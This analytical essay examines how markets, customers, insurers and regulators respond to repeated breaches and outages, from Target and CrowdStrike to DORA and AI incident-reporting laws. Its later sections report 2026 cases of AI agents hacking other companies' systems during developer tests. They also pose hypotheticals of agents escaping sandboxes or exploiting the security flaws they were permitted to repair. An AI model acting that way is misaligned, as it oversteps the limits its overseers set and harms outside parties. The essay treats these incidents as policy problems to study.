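A small reaction on the day doesn't prove that investors ignore the risk either. If they expect a company to suffer breaches, they will pay less for its shares beforehand and learn little from the breach itself. Work by Florackis and others, summarized by Akyildirim and colleagues, gives this some support. Shares of companies with high cybersecurity risk returned up to 8.3% a year more than others, but did worse when concern about such risk was high. This is consistent with investors demanding extra return for bearing the risk.

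There is good evidence that the usual reaction to a breach is small and brief, but there isn't good evidence that the reaction has shrunk because investors got used to breaches.

### What customers do

Customers react to breaches, but usually not for long. Molitor, who studies information systems at Fordham University, examined a hotel company's data breach that exposed more than 380 million customer records. The company's revenue fell after the announcement but recovered in about two months. Molitor suggests that customers may pay limited attention to privacy.

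*Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* reports a similar pattern in India. After a breach at a food delivery platform, digital payments fell 9% relative to cash payments, and the gap disappeared within three months. Breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even weaker effects. Customers could easily protect themselves by paying in cash, but most of those who switched soon went back to paying digitally.

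Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018) used a retailer's transaction records to compare customers whose information was exposed in a data breach with customers whose information was not. The affected customers cut their spending significantly. A company's total sales would show less of this drop if most of its customers were unaffected.

People often attribute such short reactions to "breach fatigue", meaning that customers have received so many notices that they no longer respond. *Combating data breach fatigue* (2018) describes a well-known piece of evidence, more than 18,000 tweets about the Office of Personnel Management breach that Rui Chen of Iowa State University and colleagues collected over two months. Each new development, such as the director's resignation, brought a burst of tweets. Activity dropped by about 35% after the first burst and by 84% after a burst near the end. Chen reads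 the quick drop as either acceptance or apathy.

The tweets show that people lost interest in one story, which happens with most news. Fatigue would mean they cared less about this breach because of earlier ones, which tweets about a single breach cannot show. The later developments may also have mattered less to the people tweeting. For example, victims learn nothing new from a director's resignation about what thieves might do with their data.

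Customers who do nothing may also be making a sensible choice. Changing hotels does not get the stolen data back, and a customer has little reason to think the next hotel is safer. Breaches are so common that anyone who left every breached company would soon run out of alternatives. Federal employees could not switch to another personnel office. When customers stay, a company may not be able to tell whether they have forgotten the breach, forgiven it or given up on finding a safer option.

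### Small losses for companies and large losses for others

*Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (Romanosky, 2016) analyzed more than 12,000 incidents and estimated that a typical one cost the company less than $200,000. This was about 0.4% of the company's annual revenue and roughly equal to its annual spending on computer security. As with share prices, a few very expensive cases pulled the average far above the typical cost.

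These are the company's costs, but most of the harm may fall on other people, which is the externality described in the first section. Suppose a breach exposes 100,000 people's records and the company spends $200,000 responding. If each victim spends an hour changing passwords and checking accounts, and an hour is worth $20, the victims lose $2 million. A $500,000 security system that would have prevented the breach would cost the company more than it saved, even though it would save the company and the victims $2.2 million combined.

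Share prices can't measure the harm from failures at organizations that have no shares. In 2012, thieves took taxpayer records from South Carolina's revenue department. Lenders then rejected more of the state's applicants for refinancing and home-improvement loans, compared with applicants in Georgia and North Carolina.

Even a very public breach can be affordable. Target, whose staff did not act on the alerts described earlier, reported a net cost of $202 million after insurance, according to McGarry. That is about $5 for each of the 40 million stolen cards and a small fraction of Target's annual sales. But the chief executive lost his job, so a breach can hurt managers much more than shareholders.

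McGarry also interviewed research analysts and investors. They considered breaches immaterial to financially sound companies and did not believe that customers changed their behavior. McGarry concluded that companies should beware of spending too much on security and should do what regulations and standard practice require. This advice is reasonable for shareholders, but it ignores the victims' losses. Schneier, by contrast, concluded from similar evidence that "the market isn't going to fix this."

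### The CrowdStrike outage

Outages can produce the same mismatch. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment.

Investors reacted much more strongly than they do to a typical breach. CrowdStrike's shares fell 11% that day and had lost about a third of their value by early August, although a wider market fall contributed to the later losses. One likely reason is that the company's own product caused the failure. Tosun points out that most data breaches do not directly affect what a company sells.

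The reaction still did not last. By late November the shares were above their price the day before the outage, and CrowdStrike reported that it had kept about 97% of its recurring revenue from existing customers. Customers stayed partly because replacing security software on thousands of computers is slow and risky, so the figure doesn't show that they thought the outage was unimportant.

CrowdStrike's customers lost far more from the outage than CrowdStrike did. Parametrix, which models outage risks for insurers, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft, most of them uninsured. CrowdStrike's revenue for that financial year was about $4 billion. Delta Air Lines put its loss at $500 million, and CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract limited CrowdStrike's liability to single-digit millions. Investors can see from the recovered share price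 that CrowdStrike survived the outage, but the price doesn't show how much its customers lost.

### Investors and customers after the AI incidents of 2026

When an AI agent breaks the limits set for it, the product itself has failed, as it did in the CrowdStrike outage. Customers and investors could therefore plausibly react strongly, but the available evidence is not enough to tell whether they did.

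The Hugging Face incident is the obvious case to examine. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21 and called the incident an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI says AI model hacked another company's systems during internal test*). OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so an event study would have to use those of Microsoft, a major investor in it. But Microsoft also made news that day, and its shares could have moved because of its deal with Mistral, a French AI company, or because of China's new AI restrictions. *OpenAI’s Hugging Face oopsie, China’s new AI restrictions, Microsoft-Mistral deal* (Nusca, 2026) covers both in the same newsletter as the incident. With only one event, no statistical method can separate the incident's effect from that of the other news.

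Even on a quiet day, the effect would have been hard to see. If Microsoft's shares are about as noisy as those in the breach studies, an abnormal fall of less than 8% over three days would not stand out from ordinary price movements. Researchers can detect smaller effects of breaches by averaging hundreds of cases, but there are few comparable AI incidents at listed companies.

Prediction markets gave a rough valuation of Anthropic before it went public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) used them to estimate that the company lost about 4% of its value on news of its third-quarter revenue. Revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, but investors had hoped for more. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown to unpopular models, concerns about data retention and a strong rival model from OpenAI. Mowshowitz also mentioned claims that the season is usually slow, but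 did not list AI incidents as a cause.

Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in that quarter, even though OpenAI's agents had caused the most publicized incident of the summer. This suggests that customers did not leave OpenAI in large numbers. A smaller effect is still possible, because a popular new model could have attracted more customers than the incident drove away. Effects on enterprise contracts are harder to observe, because customers seldom announce that they have delayed or canceled one, and they may have several reasons for doing so.

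Customers also had limited reason to react. The July attack harmed Hugging Face and happened during OpenAI's own tests, with safeguards switched off. A business that used ChatGPT for office work could reasonably conclude that its risk had hardly changed. As with breaches, continued use is mostly evidence that customers did not expect to bear the loss.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, after a year in which its own models had also hacked real systems during tests. It raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Trading opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price of $83 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The shares closed at just over $97, still 17% above the offer price, on a day when US indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan,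 *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The closing price was about 13% below the opening price.

The incidents did not keep investors away. But we can't judge from the first-day rise how much the incidents mattered, because it compares the market price with a price that Anthropic and its banks had chosen. A newly listed share also has no trading history from which to estimate α and β. Investors might have paid more without the incidents, or they might have considered them irrelevant.

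Before the sale, Anthropic warned investors about risks in its S-1, the document in which a company describes its business and risks to US regulators and potential shareholders. The filing has 90 pages on risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The same part of the filing covers Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

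The length of the risk factors section in Anthropic's IPO filing is a poor measure of how seriously the company takes any one risk. The section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400, and companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, since investors may sue over one they left out. Mowshowitz read the filing closely and thought it played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and mostly treating alignment (making models behave as intended) as an ordinary problem.

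Some analysts treat AI incidents much the same way. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes called rogue agents a real operational risk for investors rather than a "science-fiction" problem. Rolfes expected the risk to grow as agents gain more autonomy and access to real systems, and to reach investors through lawsuits, regulation, security costs, slower deployment or lost trust among business customers. This list is sensible for a shareholder and gives investors a reason to care about small incidents, but it includes harm to outsiders only to the extent that somebody makes the company pay for it.

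Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus to cover them. This could inform the public, but it would give shareholders little more reason to act. Shareholders can lose only the money they invested, so once a failure makes their shares worthless, any further harm costs them nothing as investors. Share prices are therefore least useful as a warning about the largest failures.

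## How insurance spreads the cost of failures

Cyber insurance pays part of the cost of breaches and outages in exchange for a yearly premium. It helps companies survive losses that might otherwise ruin them, but it can also make them less careful, because the insurer bears part of the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can counteract it by charging careless customers more or refusing to cover them. Researchers disagree about whether cyber insurers do this well enough to make companies more secure.

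### From application to claim

A company applying for a cyber policy answers dozens of questions about its security. The insurer may ask whether it encrypts data, installs updates regularly and uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The insurer then offers a policy, usually for one year. The policy sets a deductible, which is the part of a loss that the company pays itself, and a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of a company with a limit of $5 million per claim whose data breach leads to 50 lawsuits. Because all the lawsuits arise from one breach, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total. The policy also lists exclusions, which are causes of loss that the insurer won't pay for.

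After an attack, the company calls its insurer, which typically has a panel of law firms, forensic investigators and ransom negotiators. A lawyer from the panel often takes charge and hires the investigators. For a small company that has never had a breach, this help may be worth as much as the payout. The insurer checks the claim against the policy and pays the covered costs above the deductible. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), these costs can include ransoms, system recovery, investigations, legal costs and business interruption, which is commonly the largest.

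Insurance turns an irregular loss into a regular expense. Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of a $5 million loss, and insurance covers 80% of it. The insurer will pay out $400,000 a year on average. Insurers typically aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims, according to Trout, and at 50% the annual premium would be $800,000. The company would pay that every year, plus $1 million when the loss occurs, instead of $5 million about once a decade. Its average cost would rise from $500,000 a year to $900,000, so the policy makes sense only if the company would struggle to find $5 million at once or if its customers require it to have insurance.

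In principle, a premium could stop managers from treating a run of safe years as proof of safety, because the company pays it in those years too. But this works only if the premium rises and falls with the risk. If it depends mainly on the company's size, managers may come to see breaches as a fixed cost of doing business.

### When insurance removes the reason to prevent a loss

Suppose the same company could buy a security control for $200,000 a year that halves the chance of the loss, from 10% to 5%. The expected loss would fall from $500,000 a year to $250,000, so an uninsured company would save a net $50,000 a year. With insurance paying 80%, the company's own share of the expected loss would fall only from $100,000 to $50,000. If the insurer doesn't lower the premium for the control, the company would spend $200,000 to save $50,000, so it would not buy the control.

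| Situation | Company's yearly saving from the control | Gain after paying $200,000 for it |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Insurance, premium unchanged | $50,000 | −$150,000 |
| Insurance, premium $150,000 lower | $200,000 | $0 |
| Insurance, premium $200,000 lower | $250,000 | $50,000 |

The premium would have to fall by at least $150,000 to restore the incentive. The insurer can afford this, because the control saves it $200,000 a year in expected claims. But the insurer also has to check that the company has installed the control and keeps it working. If the checks cost more than $50,000 a year, no discount can leave both sides better off.

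The insurer could instead make the company bear more of the loss. Without a discount, though, the control would pay for itself only if the company bore at least 80% of the loss, which would defeat most of the purpose of insurance. The insurer could also refuse to insure companies that lack the control. The company would then adopt the control if insurance was worth more to it than the control's $150,000 net cost.

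A company that declines the control in this example has estimated the danger correctly and responded to the prices it faces, so it has not got used to failure.

### Do cyber insurers make companies more secure?

A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised cyber insurers. They raised premiums sharply, and many became stricter about controls such as multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says insurers' nervousness about cyberattacks made multi-factor authentication standard, although it dates the change to the 2010s.

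Insurers have improved safety before. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that fire insurers founded the association behind many US fire codes and car insurers funded a crash-testing institute. Insurers also see claims from many companies and can change their terms every year, while a new law may take much longer.

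It is hard to say how much credit cyber insurers deserve, because companies could see ransomware shutting down their competitors, and many might have adopted multi-factor authentication without an insurer's encouragement.

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurance has done little to improve security. Wolff reached a similar conclusion in a book on the industry's history. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand the market, hoping that insurers would use claims data to identify the best security practices and reward companies for adopting them. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this mostly didn't happen because insurers relied on questionnaires instead of testing computer systems, and usually based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor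 authentication even if it forgot to enable it on some old accounts. A questionnaire could also easily miss something like the remote access that T-Mobile allowed during the pandemic and left open.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks more highly of insurers. In 2017, despite two worldwide malware attacks, cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums. The share rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, but Trout attributes this mainly to the pandemic, when attackers exploited people's fears and the rush to remote work. The share later returned to its earlier level. Insured losses from the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 were between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports showed no substantial rise in premiums afterwards. The cyber insurance market has also kept growing, to nearly $15 billion worldwide in 2025, and the reinsurer Munich Re expects it to reach about $28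 billion by 2030, according to Claims Journal.

These figures show that cyber insurance is a viable business, but not whether it makes customers safer. An insurer with 1,000 customers can stay profitable by predicting their total claims, even if it doesn't know which customers are careless. But to solve the moral hazard problem, it has to know whether a particular company's controls work. Trout acknowledges that good overall results are weak evidence of how accurately insurers price individual policies.

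### Legal privilege and unwritten findings

Insurers could learn which controls work by recording how each breach happened, but lawyers have reasons to keep such records short. In the United States, legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from people who sue it, and related rules protect some documents it prepares for a lawsuit. A company that has suffered a breach expects lawsuits, so its lawyers often hire the investigators, hoping to withhold the findings too. Courts have not always allowed this, so it is safer to write down as little as possible.

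For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers, investigators and others about this problem. They found that lawyers often directed investigators not to recommend security improvements, and limited who within the company could see the findings. Some investigations produced no written report. Insurers may similarly avoid collecting details, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, because people suing their customers might obtain the records.

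A company can therefore pay for an expert investigation, fix the weakness and still have no written record to compare with the next breach. The staff who heard the findings may have left by then. NASA misjudged its O-ring damage but recorded it flight by flight, so the Rogers Commission could later link it to cold weather. Privilege has a good justification, since companies might investigate less honestly if every finding could be used against them. A rule that protected candid discussion but required a factual record of the cause would avoid some of the harm.

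### Correlated losses and the NotPetya dispute

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. It should expect to pay about $10 million a year, and it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same software, and each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it costs every company $1 million. The insurer's average yearly payout is still $10 million, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. If it collects $20 million a year in premiums, it would need 50 years without a claim to save that much.

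Cyber insurers respond to this danger by limiting how much coverage they sell and excluding some causes that could affect many customers at once. Many exclude state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. These exclusions keep insurers solvent, but they leave companies without coverage for some of the largest failures, even though the failures companies are most used to are still insured.

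The litigation over NotPetya shows how hard it can be to apply an exclusion. NotPetya was a destructive program that spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world in June 2017. The United States and several other governments blamed the Russian military. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, who refused to pay, arguing that the policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023. The parties settled in January 2024, the day before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case, so that court never ruled on whether the exclusion applied.

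Merck claimed its NotPetya losses under property insurance rather than cyber insurance, which weakens Trout's argument that cyber insurers had priced in the attack. NotPetya caused about $3 billion in insured losses, and Merck's claim was nearly half of that, but a claim on a property policy would not count against the premiums that cyber insurers collected. Cyber insurers' loss figure for 2017 may be low partly because other insurers received the claims.

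Insurers can also underestimate a danger after a series of smaller losses. Before September 11, 2001, US insurers typically covered terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. Trout writes that earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but insurers had reacted little. The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of coverage.

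A government-commissioned report estimated that serious damage to a reactor core would happen about once in 20,000 years of operating a reactor. According to a 1981 study, nuclear insurers' premiums implied a rate of about once in 400 years, and a later study of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate. These insurers can charge more for a reactor with problems, and they inspect each site themselves, so they don't depend entirely on the operator's opinion of its safety. NASA's headquarters had no comparable second opinion when Thiokol and Marshall reported that the O-rings were safe to fly.

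### New exclusions and policies for AI

Most business insurance used to cover AI without mentioning it. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), lawyers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" coverage that insurers discovered in their older policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (systems that produce content such as text, images or code).

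ISO offers three versions of the exclusion. The broadest removes generative AI from a company's general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The second removes it only from coverage for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or completed work. Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups had applied to use AI exclusions in 2026. The Information reported in April that states had approved over 80% of requests.

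However, insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved. AIG, for example, got approval but said it had no current plans to use the exclusion. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that it may not be clear what insurers have chosen until customers renew their policies. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports a stronger claim from Erin Kenneally, that many companies have already lost coverage for AI, most of them without knowing it. Kenneally's company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, so it would benefit if customers worried about such gaps.

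Some exclusions go much further than ISO's. One from the insurer W.R. Berkley would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company might lose coverage because someone suing it mentioned AI in the complaint. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) notes that an insurer with a narrower exclusion, for attacks that involved AI, may be unable to prove that the attacker used any.

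Specialist insurers are moving the other way. CSIS describes several of their products:

| Insurer | What it covers | Maximum per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | AI that performs worse than an agreed target | Not given |
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false outputs and regulatory violations | $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | AI agents certified under its own safety standard | $50 million |

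AIUC, where Trout works, requires outside evaluations every quarter, a kind of check that Schwarcz and Wolff say cyber insurers rarely made. The requirement gives developers a financial reason to keep their controls working, but it could become a formality if AIUC competes for customers by making its certificate easy to get. The market is too new for claims data to show which is happening.

### What insurers did after the 2026 incidents

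Cyber insurers reviewed their policies after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had attacked other companies during tests. Claims Journal, which interviewed eight executives at major companies as well as analysts, reported that insurers were mostly clarifying how existing coverage applied to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE, for example, said it would still cover a conventional cyber incident if AI had caused it. But insurers also discussed excluding some losses, including those from the failure of a single AI model that could hurt many customers at once.

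They also discussed agents that work as designed but make an expensive decision. Cyber policies mostly assume that someone has attacked a system or gained access without permission. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its network to repair security flaws, and the agent exploits one of the flaws and exposes private data. This is a familiar kind of data breach, but there was no outside attacker, and the agent had permission to use the network. Whether the insurer has to pay may depend partly on whether the policy's definition of a "user" includes software.

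CSIS says the insurance market reacted to the incidents with exclusions. Its main evidence is that on July 10, 2026, ISO confirmed it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. But ISO confirmed this 11 days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so it can't have been reacting to that disclosure. The drafting also doesn't contradict the executives, because ISO's existing AI exclusions are for general liability insurance, and the executives were talking about cyber policies. They do have a commercial reason to reassure customers, however.

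Insurers show little sign of having become used to AI failures. They were already growing more cautious before the summer's incidents, which raised further questions for them. But much of their caution comes from a rapid increase in lawsuits in 2024 and 2025 over matters such as copyright and harm to chatbot users. An agent that escapes its sandbox and harms nobody usually produces no claim, so an insurer may never hear of it.

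### Who pays when insurers exclude AI?

An exclusion could make a developer more careful. In the worked example, the company bought the security control when uninsured but declined it when insured. The largest AI developers already bear much of their own risk. Semafor reported in 2025 that OpenAI had secured perhaps $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, though accounts of the amount differed. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company warned investors a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

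But an uninsured loss, including one that a policy excludes, reaches the developer only if somebody can make the developer pay. In its 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a report on AI policy, the Institute for Law & AI disagreed with the draft and argued that insurance is unlikely to make AI companies bear their costs unless the law makes them liable.

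Contracts often limit a developer's liability to its customers. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers have similar terms. Several developers make an exception for intellectual property claims. Suppose a business pays $1 million a year for an agent that then causes it a $10 million loss. The business can recover at most $1 million from the developer. If its own insurer excludes AI, it has to absorb the other $9 million or pass it on to its customers. The exclusion makes the loss very visible to the business, which cannot inspect or retrain the model.

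That company might respond by using fewer agents or choosing a safer developer, which would put some indirect pressure on developers. However, only a handful of companies sell the most capable models, and even large customers report accepting terms they would refuse from other suppliers.

People outside these contracts may have even less influence. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defenses, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its account.

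If a disaster is large enough, neither liability nor ordinary insurance gives the developer sufficient incentive to prevent it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that a company has nothing more to lose once the damages exceed its assets and insurance. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets causes $50 billion of damage. Without insurance, its victims can recover at most $10 billion. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial coverage. With that much, the victims could recover up to $30 billion, and the insurers would have a strong reason to inspect the developer beforehand. The remaining $20 billion would still fall on the victims or the government.

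Trout therefore proposes requiring the major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialized insurer they jointly own. Trout argues that competition and liability already discourage many small product failures, but that companies have weaker incentives to prevent rare disasters that hurt outsiders. Trout's employer sells AI insurance, but the proposal would direct much of this business to a new institution, and Trout says the employer did not fund the research. The main difficulty is that insurers would have to price disasters that have never happened, with less evidence than nuclear insurers had.

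The gap in coverage may also close without such a requirement. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, insurance law scholars cited by CSIS, think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber insurance. But cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and its insurers needed claims to learn from. Insurers that exclude AI will pay fewer AI claims, so they will learn less about which failures are becoming more common or more expensive.

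## How regulators respond to recurring failures

A regulator can make a company pay for losses that fall on people other than its customers, investors and insurers. It can also require the company to report failures, fine it, place it under a long-term order or supervise the suppliers it depends on. These tools have changed what companies do, but companies can also learn to treat each of them as paperwork.

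### Notification laws

California's breach notification law, the first in the United States, took effect in 2003. It required companies to tell state residents when an intruder had probably obtained certain unencrypted personal data about them. Every other state had passed such a law by 2018. Supporters hoped that people who knew about a breach would protect themselves, and that companies would invest in security to avoid the expense and embarrassment of notifying people. Schneier on Security's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* describes this pressure on companies as a way to reduce an externality, because it makes them bear some of the cost that breaches impose on others.

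*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2009 to measure identity theft. States adopted disclosure laws in different years, so the study could compare states that had a law with states that did not. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier draft, which covered the years to 2007, had found a reduction of 2%.

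Even 6.1% is a modest effect. Breaches caused at most 35% of the identity thefts whose cause was known, so the laws would have prevented only about 2% of all such thefts. But the comparison may understate the benefit. A company that has to notify Californians often notifies everyone, which also helps people in states without a law. A notice may also prompt victims to complain to the FTC when they otherwise wouldn't have.

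Companies quickly became less embarrassed by data breaches. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint admitted that it had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate customers. Schneier argued that the publicity shamed ChoicePoint into improving its security, but that breaches soon became so common that they were no longer news. Companies still send letters notifying people of breaches, but most of these letters no longer describe the attack, and a standard letter can satisfy the law without explaining what went wrong.

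### The SEC's four-day rule

In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring listed companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Companies could not unreasonably delay that decision after discovering the incident.

Some companies reported more than the rule required, understandably, since the SEC could penalize them for disclosing too little but was unlikely to object to extra disclosure. In January 2024, Microsoft used the new form to report a hack that it said had not materially affected its operations. That May, Erik Gerding, who led the SEC division responsible for such filings, asked companies to put immaterial incidents, and those they had not yet assessed, under a different heading. He feared that investors would otherwise confuse minor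 incidents with important ones.

The filings don't show whether the rule made companies more secure. The rule also wasn't meant to measure harm to outsiders. A large company could reasonably have decided that investors did not need to know about a breach that seriously harmed its victims but had little effect on the company.

### Fines

T-Mobile's penalty in its FCC settlement was less than two hours of the company's revenue. The table compares the penalty with two of Facebook's fines, using each company's revenue in the year before the fine.

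| Fine | Share of annual revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2019: $5 billion, from the FTC | 9% | About a month |
| Facebook's parent Meta, 2022: €265 million, from the Irish Data Protection Commission | 0.2% | Less than a day |
| T-Mobile, 2024: $15.75 million, from the FCC | 0.02% | Less than two hours |

A fine that is a small share of revenue can still be effective if it is large compared with the cost of prevention. Suppose a security program costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a punishable breach from 50% to 20%. If the penalty is $15.75 million, the program saves the company only about $4.7 million a year in expected fines. T-Mobile had stronger reasons to improve than this example suggests, because the settlement also required it to spend $15.75 million on security, and in 2022 it had agreed to pay $350 million to settle customers' lawsuits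 over the 2021 breach.

Fines can also arrive too late to influence the people responsible. In December 2024, the Irish regulator fined Meta €251 million for a breach the company had disclosed in September 2018. After more than six years, managers could have treated the fine as an old legal expense.

### Consent orders

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Instead, it usually settles for a consent order in which the company promises to run a security or privacy program for 20 years and have an outside assessor check it every two years. If the company breaks the order, the FTC can seek a fine.

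Facebook agreed to such an order in 2011. The accounting firm PwC assessed its privacy program for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that the controls were working effectively. During that period, the company learned that Cambridge Analytica held Facebook users' data. An assessor who mainly tests whether a company follows its own written program can easily miss a danger that the program doesn't address. Target similarly passed a security assessment two months before its breach.

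The order still gave the FTC the legal basis for the $5 billion fine, and the new order that came with the fine made Mark Zuckerberg personally certify compliance. But the FTC could impose the fine only after the first order had failed to prevent the violation.

### Supervising critical suppliers

One bank can do little about a cloud provider that hundreds of other banks also use. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. They must keep a register of their technology contracts, test their systems and plan how to leave a supplier that supports an important function. They must also report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

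DORA also lets EU financial regulators supervise the suppliers themselves. In November 2025, a month after the AWS outage described earlier, they named the first 19 critical suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The regulators can inspect these companies and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection risks daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue, for up to six months.

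Regulators' recommendations under DORA are not binding on the supplier, although regulators can publicize a refusal and, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using the service. That order is hard to carry out if the firms have no other supplier to use. A bank's exit plan can also become a formality if the bank updates it every year but never tries moving any of its systems. DORA is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on outages.

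### What a reporting threshold leaves out

Regulators cannot review every fault, so each reporting rule sets a threshold, which determines the failures they can learn from. The SEC's threshold was based on importance to investors, while DORA's depends on factors such as the number of clients affected, the length of the disruption and the cost. A rule that covers only actual harm leaves out near misses, even informative ones.

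Suppose AI agents escape from their developers' sandboxes 25 times in one year, 50 times in the next and 100 times in the third, and that each escape has a 1% chance of causing reportable harm. The chance that none of the 175 escapes causes such harm is 0.99¹⁷⁵, or about 17%. A regulator who hears only about harm could therefore receive no reports for three years while the annual number of escapes quadrupled. If developers had to report every escape, the regulator would see the increase by the second year.

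DORA's detailed rules offer a partial remedy. Most financial firms must check every month for recurring incidents. If incidents with the same apparent root cause happen at least twice within six months and together would meet the threshold for a major incident, the firm must report them as one. This is one of the few rules that treat repetition as a reason to pay more attention. However, the firm still has to recognize the shared cause, and it was debatable whether T-Mobile's four breaches had one. The rule would also miss a series of escapes that caused no harm.

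### When must an AI developer report an incident?

As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027, and both set a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

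| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A "serious incident" that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | A "critical safety incident", which requires actual harm or a particular kind of deception by the model | Same definition as California |
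| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state, with an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Does an escape during internal testing count? | Disputed | Only if it meets the definition, which is unlikely without injury | Same as California |

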